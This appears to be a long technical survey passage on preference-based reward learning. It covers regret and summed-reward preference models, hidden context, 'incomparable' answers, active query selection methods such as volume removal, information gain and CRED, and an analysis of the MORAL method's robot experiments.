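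Knox and colleagues tested this on people recruited online, who first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid and then compared short clips of it. On 1,812 answers from 50 people, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model thus typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed rewards and 50% for guessing. The improvement is small, but the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the system learned from roughly 18 to 90 answers. Both models always did so with 180 or more.

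The two models agree if both trajectories start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance. MORAL's delivery robot works on randomly generated grids, so its runs can start from very different situations. Suppose it delivers all three packages within reach in one run, and four out of twelve in another. An owner who judges the robot's decisions may prefer the first run. A system that only adds up deliveries would treat her answer as evidence that she doesn't care much about deliveries.

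*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people's answers follow regret but the system assumes they follow summed rewards. The function it learns then measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. That depends on the surroundings as well as on what the person wants, so the function could mislead the robot after the surroundings change.

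Using regret has its own drawbacks. V\* and Q\* depend on the reward, so the system has to recompute or approximate them for every weighting it considers. The model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when the task is unfamiliar.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's answers instead of the model. In one experiment they varied only the question, with nine people per version. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed rewards. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" moved answers towards regret, but too little to be significant, perhaps because people already tended to answer by regret.

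Teaching people to calculate either summed rewards or regret had a clearer effect on their answers, with ten people per group. But when they moved on to a different game, only the training in summed rewards still had a significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired the other group.

Getting people to follow the model did not guarantee better learning, either. In the original game, the group trained to use summed rewards followed that model more closely, yet the system learned worse rewards from their answers than from those of untrained people. The study's explanation is that summed-reward answers can reveal only limited information about the rewards. For example, adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change any comparison between clips of equal length. But if the constant turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, a robot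 whose task ends at the goal will learn to avoid the goal.

### Context the system cannot see

A driver might put speed first on the way to work and comfort first on Sundays. If the system doesn't record the day, she will seem to contradict herself. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the system's data, such as the day, the criterion a rater had in mind, or the rater's identity.

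Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option, then under mild conditions the fitted reward still ranks options by their average utility. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context affects some options more than others. In one of their simulations, each option is a number between 0 and 1, and its average utility is that number. Below 0.8, the utility always equals the number. From 0.8 upwards, it is either double the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Option 0.9 then wins only half of its comparisons, the same share as option 0.4, so the fitted reward ranks the two as equals.

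They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited answers. As a partial remedy, they learn a distribution of possible scores for each option, which is wide where hidden context matters. They tested this on human judgements of chatbot answers, with about half the judgements concerning helpfulness and half harmlessness. For 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, a standard reward fitted to all the judgements scored the harmful answer higher. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

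*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that this remedy ignores who gave each answer, although the same hidden context usually affects all of a person's answers. MORAL avoids the problem when one owner answers all 25 questions. Anonymous answers from a mixed group are harder to use. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the different types of people in such a group requires rankings of three or more options, not just comparisons of two.

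The same overview points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different feature stands out in each pair. A model that gives each trajectory a single score cannot represent such a cycle, whatever weights it uses.

The system may also misperceive the trajectory itself. If a robot's camera missed a broken vase, the owner's reaction to the run will be hard to explain. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that errors in the system's state estimates add a separate term to the error in the learned rewards. Asking more questions reduces sampling error but does not correct the state estimates.

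### When neither trajectory is better

These repairs mostly assume that a person could rank any two trajectories if she had to. Drago and colleagues drop this assumption and allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. People may call two trajectories incomparable because they lack information or find the question unclear, but Drago and colleagues model the case where each trajectory is better on a different objective. They cite experiments in which people deferred decisions more often when the options conflicted, and people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

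Let δ be the vector of differences in utility between the two trajectories, with one number per objective. Drago and colleagues require a model to meet these conditions:

- If the first trajectory is far better on every objective, "first better" is the most likely answer, and likewise for the second.
- If all the differences are zero, "equally good" is the most likely answer.
- If each trajectory is far better on some objective, "incomparable" is the most likely answer.

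Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score h:

h(first better) = (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

h(second better) = −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

h(equally good) = α

h(incomparable) = γ √d std(δ) + β

The probability of an answer is exp(h) for that answer divided by the sum of exp(h) over all four answers. The number of objectives is d, and std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, which is large when the objectives disagree. The parameters α and β set how readily the person answers "equally good" or "incomparable", and γ sets how sensitive they are to conflict. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, this is the Davidson model.

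With two objectives, α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, a difference of (2, −2) has a sum of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so the scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.83. The probability of "incomparable" is exp(2.83)/(1 + 1 + 1.65 + 16.92), or about 0.82.

| Difference | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (3, −1) | 13% | 2% | 8% | 78% |
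| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (1, 1) | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| (4, 0.2) | 33% | <1% | 7% | 60% |

The table shows how being unable to choose between two trajectories differs from finding them equally good. Improving the first trajectory by 1 on both objectives turns (0, 0) into (1, 1), and "first better" becomes the most likely answer. The same improvement turns (2, −2) into (3, −1), but "incomparable" is still by far the most likely answer.

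In the last row, the first trajectory is better on both objectives, yet the model usually predicts "incomparable". This happens because the standard deviation measures how much the differences vary, even if they all have the same sign. Drago and colleagues show that preventing this requires γ to be below about 0.71 with two objectives, and between about 0.31 and 0.61 with three. With four or more, no value of γ both prevents it and meets the original conditions.

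The paper is mainly theoretical and illustrates its results on a small grid. Human data might show whether people's "incomparable" answers follow the formula, but both delivery-van studies allowed "can't tell" answers and then excluded them.

### Why the fit is harder

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the loss for each answer is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. This loss is convex in the utility difference, so it never curves downwards. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, the loss is also convex in the weights, and gradient descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global one.

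Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their conditions has a convex loss for all four answers. To see this for two objectives, suppose all four losses were convex, and consider the differences (t, −t) as t goes from very negative to very positive.

1. A convex curve that stays below some ceiling in both directions must be flat. So any answer that keeps some probability at both ends of this line has the same probability all along it.
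2. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer at both ends, so it has a constant probability c. In the middle, "equally good" must be more likely than c, so c is less than one half.
3. At each end, the other three answers share more than half the probability, but each must stay below c. At least two of them therefore keep some probability there.
4. "Equally good" is above c in the middle and below c at the ends. It is not constant, so it must vanish at one end or both.
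5. If it vanishes at both ends, the two preference answers keep some probability at both ends and are constant. But then the probability left for "equally good" is constant too, which is a contradiction.
6. If it vanishes at only one end, convexity means that its probability never falls on the way to the other end. It would then be above c at that end, which is also a contradiction.

As a result, training can settle on parameters that are only locally best. The paper's error bound for such solutions includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, the paper gives a procedure that finds the best parameters by solving a finite number of convex problems. It leaves an efficient procedure for three objectives as an open question.

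### What the four answers can identify

Even with unlimited data and perfect fitting, the answers leave some things undetermined. The formula uses only the sum of the differences and their spread. If the questions are varied enough, the system can learn the sum for every pair of trajectories, but it can learn the spread only up to a constant factor, because doubling the spread and halving γ gives the same predictions.

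With two objectives, differences of (2, −2) and (−2, 2) give identical predictions, so the system can learn that the objectives conflict without learning which one is safety. One question about safety alone could resolve the remaining ambiguity.

With three objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the four answers equally well. For example, (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) fit equally well because they have the same sum and the same spread, although the trajectory is better on one objective and level on the others in the first case, and worse on one and better on two in the second.

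This ambiguity affects which policies the system can find. A policy that is best for the sum of the learned rewards is also best for the sum of the true ones. With two objectives, every policy that is best under some positive weighting of the learned rewards is Pareto-optimal under the true rewards, but if the system overestimates γ, it may miss policies that strongly favour one objective. With three objectives, policies for nearly equal weights are still Pareto-optimal, but those for very unequal weights may be only approximately so. An owner who cares almost entirely about safety would need to answer questions about the separate values as well.

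## Choosing which trajectories to ask about

A preference model turns an answer into evidence, but the robot still has to choose the question. Suppose it asks an owner to compare a run with three deliveries and three people helped against a run in which it stood still. She will choose the busy run whatever her weights are, so the robot uses one of its 25 questions and learns nothing about them. The usual reason to choose questions carefully is to save people's time. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) adds that active learning concentrates on the parts of the reward that earlier answers left uncertain, which makes it attractive for avoiding errors that are hard to detect.

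Designers have to decide both how to score a possible question and where to get the pairs of trajectories to score. Even the best scoring rule can't produce a good question if all the available pairs look alike.

### Volume removal

MORAL's score comes from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). We can picture the possible weightings as points in a region, and assume for now that people never make mistakes. If the owner prefers A to B, the robot can delete every weighting under which B would score higher. Each question cuts the region in two, and the answer determines which piece to keep. The best question cuts it into equal pieces, because an uneven cut will probably delete only the smaller one.

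When people do make mistakes, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each weighting w by P(answer | w) instead of deleting any. Before rescaling, the probability that remains is the average of P(answer | w) over the current distribution, so the answer has removed

1 − E_w[P(answer | w)]

The robot doesn't know which answer it will get, so MORAL uses the smaller of the two possible amounts:

score(A, B) = min(E_w[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E_w[1 − P(B preferred | w)])

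The two preference probabilities add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 whenever the average prediction is an even split.

Suppose the earlier owner's two possible weightings, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), are equally likely. She picks the (3, 0) run over the (0, 3) run with probability 0.86 under the first and 0.14 under the second. The average is 0.5, so the pair gets the top score. But a pair made of the same run twice also gets the top score, because she picks each copy with probability 0.5 under both weightings. Her answer halves the probability of both weightings, so they return to their previous values after rescaling.

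Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that a question whose options are identical trajectories always maximizes the volume removal objective, however many options it has. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because search algorithms fail to find this maximum and instead return a locally good question, which may be more informative.

The problem gets worse once the owner starts answering. After she picks the (3, 0) run, the two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14, and the model predicts that she would pick it again with probability 0.76. The pair's score drops to 0.24, while the useless question, which compares two identical runs, still scores 0.5 and now ranks higher.

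MORAL may have avoided this through a shortcut. When sampling from the posterior, Peschl and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry probability with

min(1, exp(w·(R(A) − R(B))))

This assigns 1 to choosing the better run and a smaller value to choosing the worse one. The two values add up to more than 1, so they aren't true probabilities. For identical runs, both answers get 1, so neither removes anything and the score is 0. For (3, 0) against (0, 3), each answer removes nothing under the hypothesis it fits and 1 − exp(−1.8) = 0.83 under the other, which averages to 0.42. Peschl and colleagues write their score with Bradley-Terry probabilities and do not say whether their program used the substitute for scoring as well. Their active questions outperformed random ones, so the flaw can't have ruined that experiment.

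### Information gain

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues instead choose the question that should reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The expected gain is

H(w) − E[H(w | answer)] = E[log₂ p(w | answer) − log₂ p(w)]

By Bayes' rule, p(w | answer)/p(w) equals P(answer | w)/P(answer). Substituting this gives

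gain = E[log₂ P(answer | w) − log₂ P(answer)] = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)]

The robot can compute this from the preference model and a sample of weightings, with about as much computation as volume removal. H(answer) is how unsure the robot is about what the owner will say. The term after the minus sign is how unsure it would still be if it knew her weights, which reflects how unsure she is herself. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the owner can give confidently.

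For two identical runs, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. For (3, 0) against (0, 3), the owner's uncertainty is 0.59 bits, so the gain is 0.41 bits. The table compares the scores for several pairs, with both hypotheses equally likely.

| Pair of runs | Volume removal, Bradley-Terry | Volume removal, substitute | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) and (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
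| Two identical runs | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

With Bradley-Terry probabilities, volume removal doesn't distinguish between the last four pairs. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues simulated 100 random users on each of four robot tasks and learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four.

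The robot picks one question at a time because finding the best whole series is computationally infeasible in general. There is a proven limit on how much information this loses. For example, if the set of possible questions is finite and the sampling is exact, a robot that asks three times as many questions as the best series contains is guaranteed at least 95% of the information that series would provide.

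However, some information about the weights doesn't help the robot choose a policy. In the example with three policies, the robot chooses the full-time courier whenever the weight on deliveries is above 0.5. Choosing questions by information gain may still lead to questions about whether the weight is 0.7 or 0.9, although the robot would behave the same way in both cases.

### Where the candidate trajectories come from

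MORAL takes its candidates from the runs that the current policy produces during training. It samples pairs of runs and uses the best pair found since the last question for the next one. This adds almost no computation, because training needs the runs anyway. But if the robot already spends all its time on deliveries, most pairs will look like (10, 0) against (9, 0), and a person's choice between those doesn't show how much they care about helping. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that the method can get stuck at a local optimum. For environments where the relevant events are rare, they suggest using a separate policy that explores to find questions.

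Another option is to generate a large pool of trajectory pairs in advance and search it. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues did this with 500,000 pairs generated from random actions. Sadigh and colleagues instead construct a new pair for each question, searching for trajectories that respect the vehicle's dynamics and remove the most volume. In a simulated driving task, their method converged faster than methods that weren't active or didn't construct their own questions.

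*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) tests both choosing pairs of trajectories from a pool and generating new pairs. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead by minimising an objective function, carries out the first step, and plans again. Engineers find this objective hard to write, so the method learns it from comparisons between trajectories. The test system was three masses joined by springs. A simulated judge preferred the trajectory that settled sooner or, if they tied, the one with the smaller peak force.

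The pool method scores each pair of trajectories by multiplying uncertainty, which is highest when the predicted answer is an even split, by diversity. Nearly identical trajectories always look uncertain, a flaw shared with volume removal, so the diversity measure adds the distance between the two trajectories to the pair's distance from earlier questions. The other method picks a starting state far from previous ones and runs the current controller and a randomly chosen alternative from there. The expert then judges which did better.

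Both methods started with 20 answers and asked for 20 more. El Hasnaouy and colleagues compared the resulting controllers with one trained on 300 answers, using 200 new starting states. On average, the controller from the pool method settled in 8.48 steps, the one from newly made pairs in 9.55, and the one trained on 300 answers in 8.86. The judge preferred the pool method's controller to the 300-answer one in 101 cases, and preferred the other method's controller to it in 98. Choosing 20 questions at random gave worse results than either method.

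The saving may be smaller with real people. The judge never made a mistake. Also, in each round the researchers trained two versions of the controller and kept the one with the better worst-case settling time on ten test states. They point out that a person would have to answer extra questions to make that choice.

They also compare only trajectories that begin in the same state. Otherwise a person would prefer a run that starts at the goal to even the best run that starts far away, regardless of how well each was driven. MORAL's runs take place on different random grids, so its questions lack this safeguard.

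### Trajectories for rival weights

Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, start from the hypotheses that the robot needs to tell apart. Their method, CRED, works as follows:

1. Sample weightings from the posterior and keep a few that differ as much as possible.
2. For each one, find the trajectory that would be best if those weights were right.
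3. Score every pair of these trajectories by information gain.
4. Change the environment, for example by turning a grass path into gravel, and repeat steps 2 and 3. After a set number of environments, ask about the best pair found.

A search method called Bayesian optimisation decides which environment to try next, using a statistical model of the scores so far.

In the delivery example, step 2 would produce the full-time courier and the full-time helper, and comparing the two would give 0.98 bits of information. Step 4 helps when the existing environment can't separate two values, such as efficiency and sustainability on the Shanghai roads. A simulated map could separate them by including a fast road that wastes fuel.

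Tung and colleagues tested this on 10 simulated users, in a grid with four kinds of terrain and on a street map. CRED converged within 15 questions. The next-best method, which chose among random trajectories, took about 25 when it converged at all. They then measured how much reward each method lost in new environments because of errors in the learned weights:

| Source of questions | New grids | New street maps |
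|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Policy for the average weights | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Policy for the average weights, altered environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Rival weights only | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED (rival weights and altered environments) | 0.70% | 0.01% |

Neither half of the method beat random trajectories by itself, probably because competing weights often lead to the same route in a fixed environment and a single policy reveals little in any environment. The results varied a lot, and the method was significantly better than all the alternatives only in the grid results.

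*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to a simulated lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and a delivery robot. The correlation between the true and learned rewards reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 respectively. When the questions came from a policy trained on the average weights, with some random actions added, the correlation levelled off at around 0.6 after about eight questions. MORAL gets its questions in much the same way, so this is the closest available test of its source of candidates, although MORAL's grids vary more than the fixed environment in this test. Randomly altered environments did worse than chosen ones, except that random trajectories in random environments did well in the delivery task.

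The main drawback is computation. Finding the best route on a map for each rival weighting is quick, but MORAL's delivery robot needed 8 million training steps for one policy. If training took that long for each rival, five rivals for each of 25 questions would require a billion steps, even without altering the environment. CRED also assumes that people's weights stay the same in the altered environments, which would be false for a driver who puts sustainability first only in densely populated areas.

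Demonstrations can also help to choose questions. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines demonstrations with comparisons because good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics, while learning a complicated reward from comparisons alone is slow. The robot learns from the demonstrations first, so it can skip questions whose answers they already suggest. MORAL starts with uniform weights, but it already has a policy that imitates each expert. Peschl and colleagues did not try showing the owner a run by the helper's imitator next to one by the cleaner's, but this would probably give some of CRED's benefit without any extra training.

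### Informative but irrelevant questions

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that informative questions can fail to help a robot with what it is currently learning. In their example, a robot struggling to pick up blocks asks a question and gets advice about not harming people.

In one experiment that demonstrated the problem, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. The training algorithm stored old trajectories and asked about those on which several reward networks disagreed most. These were mostly in places the current policy no longer visited, so the answers improved the reward there but did little for the policy.

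Their remedy is to pick questions at random from the ten most recent trajectories. They also train the policy more on recent experience and cut each answered clip into shorter ones for extra training data. On six locomotion tasks and three manipulation tasks, with a simulated judge, this combination generally learned more from the same number of answers than two established methods that select questions by disagreement. It did worse when 20% or 50% of the questions came from older experience.

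This seems to conflict with CRED, which does well by looking beyond the current policy. The results probably differ because the systems learn different things. Hu and colleagues train a neural network to assign a reward to every state and action, so an answer about one region gives little information about another. CRED and MORAL learn only a few weights on rewards they already have, so a trade-off learned in one place applies everywhere. A question about an unfamiliar trajectory is therefore less likely to be wasted in MORAL. But MORAL's learned rewards are least reliable in states that the imitating policies rarely visited, so the trajectory's returns could be wrong and the answer misleading.

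The robot example also shows a drawback of asking only about current behaviour. Advice about not harming people may be irrelevant to picking up blocks, but it would be better to get that advice before the robot is near anyone.

Hu and colleagues note that earlier studies often found elaborate selection barely better than random. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *LEMUR*, a system that learns a separate reward from each of several simulated teachers. On a simulated running robot, choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large gave only a modest gain over choosing pairs at random. Clip length mattered more. With 300 questions per teacher, clips of 35 steps or a single step led to faster learning at first, but clips of 50 steps overtook them. The comparison is per question, though, and longer clips take people longer to watch.

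LEMUR's result is weak evidence against information gain. Its sampler selects pairs with uncertain answers without subtracting the teacher's own uncertainty, so a pair of nearly identical clips can get a high score. The standard version of LEMUR also draws its pairs from the robot's initial exploration, where the mismatch described by Hu and colleagues could arise. Still, random selection is a strong baseline when questions take little effort to answer, and anyone proposing a more complicated method should compare the two.

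### Questions people can answer

Suppose a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. In an example from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, a robot using volume removal asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The question splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody could see the difference between the two. Choosing questions by information gain avoids this one because the person's answer would be close to random.

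Fifteen people compared volume removal and information gain in simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 did so with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. In simulations, adding an "about equal" option improved both methods and meant that identical trajectories no longer maximised volume removal, but the robot still learned faster with information gain.

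In Tung and colleagues' 2026 study, 25 participants answered six questions per method in each of two tasks. On the table task, the median correlation between true and learned rewards was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random trajectories in random environments, and 0.51 for the average-weights policy. On the delivery task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. These advantages for CRED were all significant except the one over random trajectories on the table task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 against 4.5 and 5 for the other two methods, and reported less mental effort.

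However, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. This gave the researchers a correct answer to compare against, but it also meant participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. The study shows that people can communicate a given preference in six questions, but not how well they can answer when two of their own values conflict.

This could be a serious problem for information gain, because Bradley-Terry treats a question as easy whenever the weighted totals are far apart. An owner with weights of (0.8, 0.2) should find (10, 0) against (0, 10) very easy, since the totals are 8 and 2. Yet this is also the pair with the sharpest conflict between deliveries and helping, and the model by Drago and colleagues predicts that people will call such pairs incomparable. If we apply that model to the owner's weighted returns, with the same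 illustrative parameters as before, the scores change completely:

| Pair of runs | Gain under Bradley-Terry (bits) | Chance of "incomparable" | Gain with four answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.06 | 35% | 0.02 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 0.41 | 65% | 0.09 |
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 0.98 | 98% | 0.02 |

"Incomparable" is equally likely under both hypotheses here, so that answer doesn't help distinguish them. The most extreme pair goes from best to nearly useless, and the moderate pair becomes the best of the three. Real people may be more decisive than these parameters imply, but a robot that uses the wrong preference model to choose questions may keep asking ones its owner can't answer.

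Designers can also favour simple questions by subtracting a penalty from the information gain. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues tried a penalty that favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which should be easier to interpret. Asking about such pairs makes sense if the robot doesn't know whether people like or dislike the feature. If value weights can't be negative, a pair that differs only in the number of people helped has an obvious answer, so the trajectories in a useful pair have to differ in at least two values.

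### When choices and reasons conflict

An easy choice can still mislead the system. The driver whose sister lives near the highway answers easily, but the robot infers that she cares about fuel. More questions of the same kind may strengthen this mistake, because every hypothesis in the model explains her choices by value weights, and information gain can only distinguish between hypotheses in the model.

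Asking for reasons can reveal the problem. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues propose asking follow-up questions when a person's choices conflict with her stated reasons. If the driver mentions her sister, the system could offer the same two routes for a day when her sister is away. If she switches to the city route, her highway choice was poor evidence about sustainability. If she stays on the highway, fuel may matter to her even though she didn't mention it. The system therefore doesn't have to assume in advance whether her choices or her reasons are more trustworthy.

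### Batches and when to stop

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that choosing each question after the previous answer takes computation time and prevents people from answering in parallel. MORAL's delivery experiment spread 25 questions over 8 million training steps, so a human owner would have to come back every 320,000 steps. With batches of five, she would come back only five times.

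Batch methods look for questions that are informative together, rather than taking the five highest-scoring ones, which may be nearly identical. In the two-hypothesis example, asking about (3, 0) and (0, 3) once gains 0.41 bits. Asking twice gains 0.62 bits in total rather than 0.82, because the second answer partly repeats the first. Even a well-chosen batch loses some efficiency, because its questions are all chosen before any are answered.

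MORAL, CRED and El Hasnaouy's methods all stop after a fixed number of questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues propose giving each question a cost and stopping when no question's expected information exceeds its cost. They set the cost using 100 simulated users, and the rule then stopped close to the best time for 100 others. However, the cost has to be in bits, and it is hard to convert a person's time into bits.

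They also prove that this rule is optimal, but the proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance. A robot that can react to answers sometimes does better by continuing. Suppose the owner has picked the (3, 0) run once, and the same pair is the only one available. Asking again would gain 0.21 bits on average. If each question carries a penalty of 0.22 bits, a robot following the rule stops. But there is a 24% chance that she would pick the other run, which would return the hypotheses to even odds. A further question would then gain 0.41 bits on average, or 0.19 after the penalty. A 24% chance of that net gain adds about 0.05 bits on average, more than the 0.01 lost on the first question, so the robot should ask.

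## Training a policy while asking questions

A person can answer a question in seconds, but using the answer to improve a policy takes a great deal of simulated practice. MORAL trains a single policy, pausing now and then to ask about two of its runs and adjust the reward. The alternative is to train policies for many reward weights and find out later which policy each person wants.

### How the loop works

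Once Peschl and colleagues have learned and normalised the experts' rewards, their program trains the policy on a combination of them, using the average weights under the posterior. The weights are equal until the first answer. Between questions, the program repeats a cycle of running the policy 12 times, using the results to improve it slightly, and scoring one pair of those runs as a possible question. After a fixed number of steps, it shows the expert the highest-scoring pair since the last question and updates the weights with the answer.

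In the delivery job, the 320,000 steps between questions make up 6,400 runs. Every 12 runs yield one candidate pair, so each question is the best of about 530 pairs.

MORAL trains its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but offers no incentive to raise the action's probability by more than 10% in one update. PPO learns only from fresh runs, so MORAL never trains on rewards calculated under outdated weights.

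Because the score is a weighted sum, the policy that scores highest under the average weights also has the highest expected score, given the answers so far. But it may not suit any possible owner very well. For example, the earlier owner's weights are equally likely to be (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). Under the average weights, a policy with returns of (6, 6) scores 6, while the full-time courier and the full-time helper each score 5. But under her actual weights, one of those two would score 8.

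### Saving people and fighting a fire

Peschl and colleagues first tested the loop with one expert and one hand-written reward. In their Emergency environment, an agent has 75 steps to rescue six lost people on a 6-by-6 grid. The hand-written reward gives the agent 0.1 points for each step it spends in the corner that holds a fire extinguisher, and no points for rescuing people. The program learned a second reward from 50 demonstrations by a simulated expert who saves as many people as possible.

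A simulated judge then answered 25 questions, spread over 6 million training steps. It always preferred the run that saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After ten questions, the agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time on the fire. With 25 questions, it saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40.1 steps at the extinguisher. The average doesn't show whether the agent missed rescues because it ran out of time or because it fought the fire instead, a trade the judge would always reject.

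After 1,000 questions, Christiano's method, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone, saved 5.62 people and spent 12.3 steps at the extinguisher. The difference from MORAL in rescues is within the reported spread, so MORAL was clearly better only at fighting the fire. Peschl and colleagues suggest that a single reward network can lose what it has learned about the fire while it is learning to save more people.

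MORAL also needed less training than the rival method, which trained for 12 million steps. The paper's results list 3 million steps for MORAL's policy, but its text and settings give 6 million. Learning the expert's reward took another 3 million.

### Deliveries with conflicting experts

The delivery job adds a second expert, so the program weighs three rewards: one hand-written for deliveries, one learned from the helper and one learned from the cleaner. The simulated judge has a target ratio of deliveries to people helped to tiles cleaned. Peschl and colleagues set each term of the ratio to 1, 2 or 3 and tried all 27 combinations, which give 25 distinct ratios. To compare two runs, the judge converts each run's three totals into shares and picks the run whose shares have the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target ratio.

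Most of the resulting policies came close to the requested ratio, and few did worse than another policy on every objective. The agent broke more vases when deliveries had more weight. For some ratios, it still avoided the vases while delivering a reasonable number of packages.

However, the divergence measures only proportions. If the judge's target ratio is 3:1:1, a run with three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned matches it perfectly. A run with totals of 9, 5 and 4 has a divergence of 0.02, so the judge prefers the first run, though few owners would, since the second achieves at least three times as much of everything. MORAL's model can't represent a wish for less work, which probably helped it here, but a low divergence doesn't show how much the robot gets done.

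In one of two further tests with the same ratios, Peschl and colleagues compared active questions with random ones. More active questions brought the policies steadily closer to the requested ratios. Random questions helped less, and 50 of them gave worse results than 25. The authors suspect this is because all the questions come from the current policy's runs, which tend to be similar unless the program looks for contrasts.

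In the other test, the judge answered some of 50 active questions at random. Making 10% of the answers random increased the error sharply, and further noise increased it less. Even with 30% random answers, active questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. Since a random answer is right half the time, 30% noise means about 15% wrong answers. The mistakes were also independent of the question, but people probably make more mistakes on pairs where values conflict, which active selection favours.

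The paper also describes an attempt to corrupt the policy by always answering that the run with more broken vases was better. The experiment used 25 such answers, removed the delivery reward, and kept the two experts' rewards. Over three training runs, the average number of broken vases still fell. Both experts avoid vases and MORAL allows no negative weights, so the answers could reduce the penalty for breaking vases but not turn it into a reward.

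This protection holds only if every reward supports the norm, and the delivery reward does not. Suppose breaking a vase subtracts 4 points under the helper's reward and 3 under the cleaner's, and delivering a package adds 1 point under the hand-written delivery reward. With weights of 0.05 on each expert's reward and 0.9 on the delivery reward, a broken vase subtracts 0.35 and a delivered package adds 0.9. The robot will then break one or even two vases to deliver one more package. An owner who cares only about packages could cause this without wanting any vases broken.

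### How fair was the comparison?

The number of questions is a poor measure of what each method learned from. MORAL used 25 questions and its rival used 1,000, but MORAL also had demonstrations and a hand-written reward, which the rival lacked. The 50 demonstrations in Emergency record up to 3,750 choices among nine actions, or at most about 11,900 bits of information, while 1,000 comparisons supply at most 1,000 bits. Both figures are upper limits, and the actual amounts may be lower.

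The comparison in Delivery is harder to defend. Christiano's method got 5,000 questions for each of three ratios, and the judge preferred whichever run was closer, by mean squared error, to the average results that MORAL had achieved. Peschl and colleagues did this because the original judge ignores vases. But it makes MORAL's results the target, so Christiano's method could at best match MORAL. A run that delivered more packages and broke fewer vases than MORAL's average could lose to a run that was closer to that average.

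Squared error may also help explain why the rival ignored vases in two of the three tests, because missing the target by four deliveries adds 16 to the total squared error, while missing it by one vase adds only 1. The authors suspect there was a shortage of relevant questions, which may have contributed too.

The experiments show that MORAL can use three sources of information together, and that a few questions are enough to adjust the balance between the rewards once it has them. They don't show that it would beat a comparison-based method given the same information. A fairer test would start that method's reward network from the same demonstrations, an approach from earlier work that Peschl and colleagues mention. It would also use a judge whose preferences didn't depend on either method's results.

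### Training for many weights

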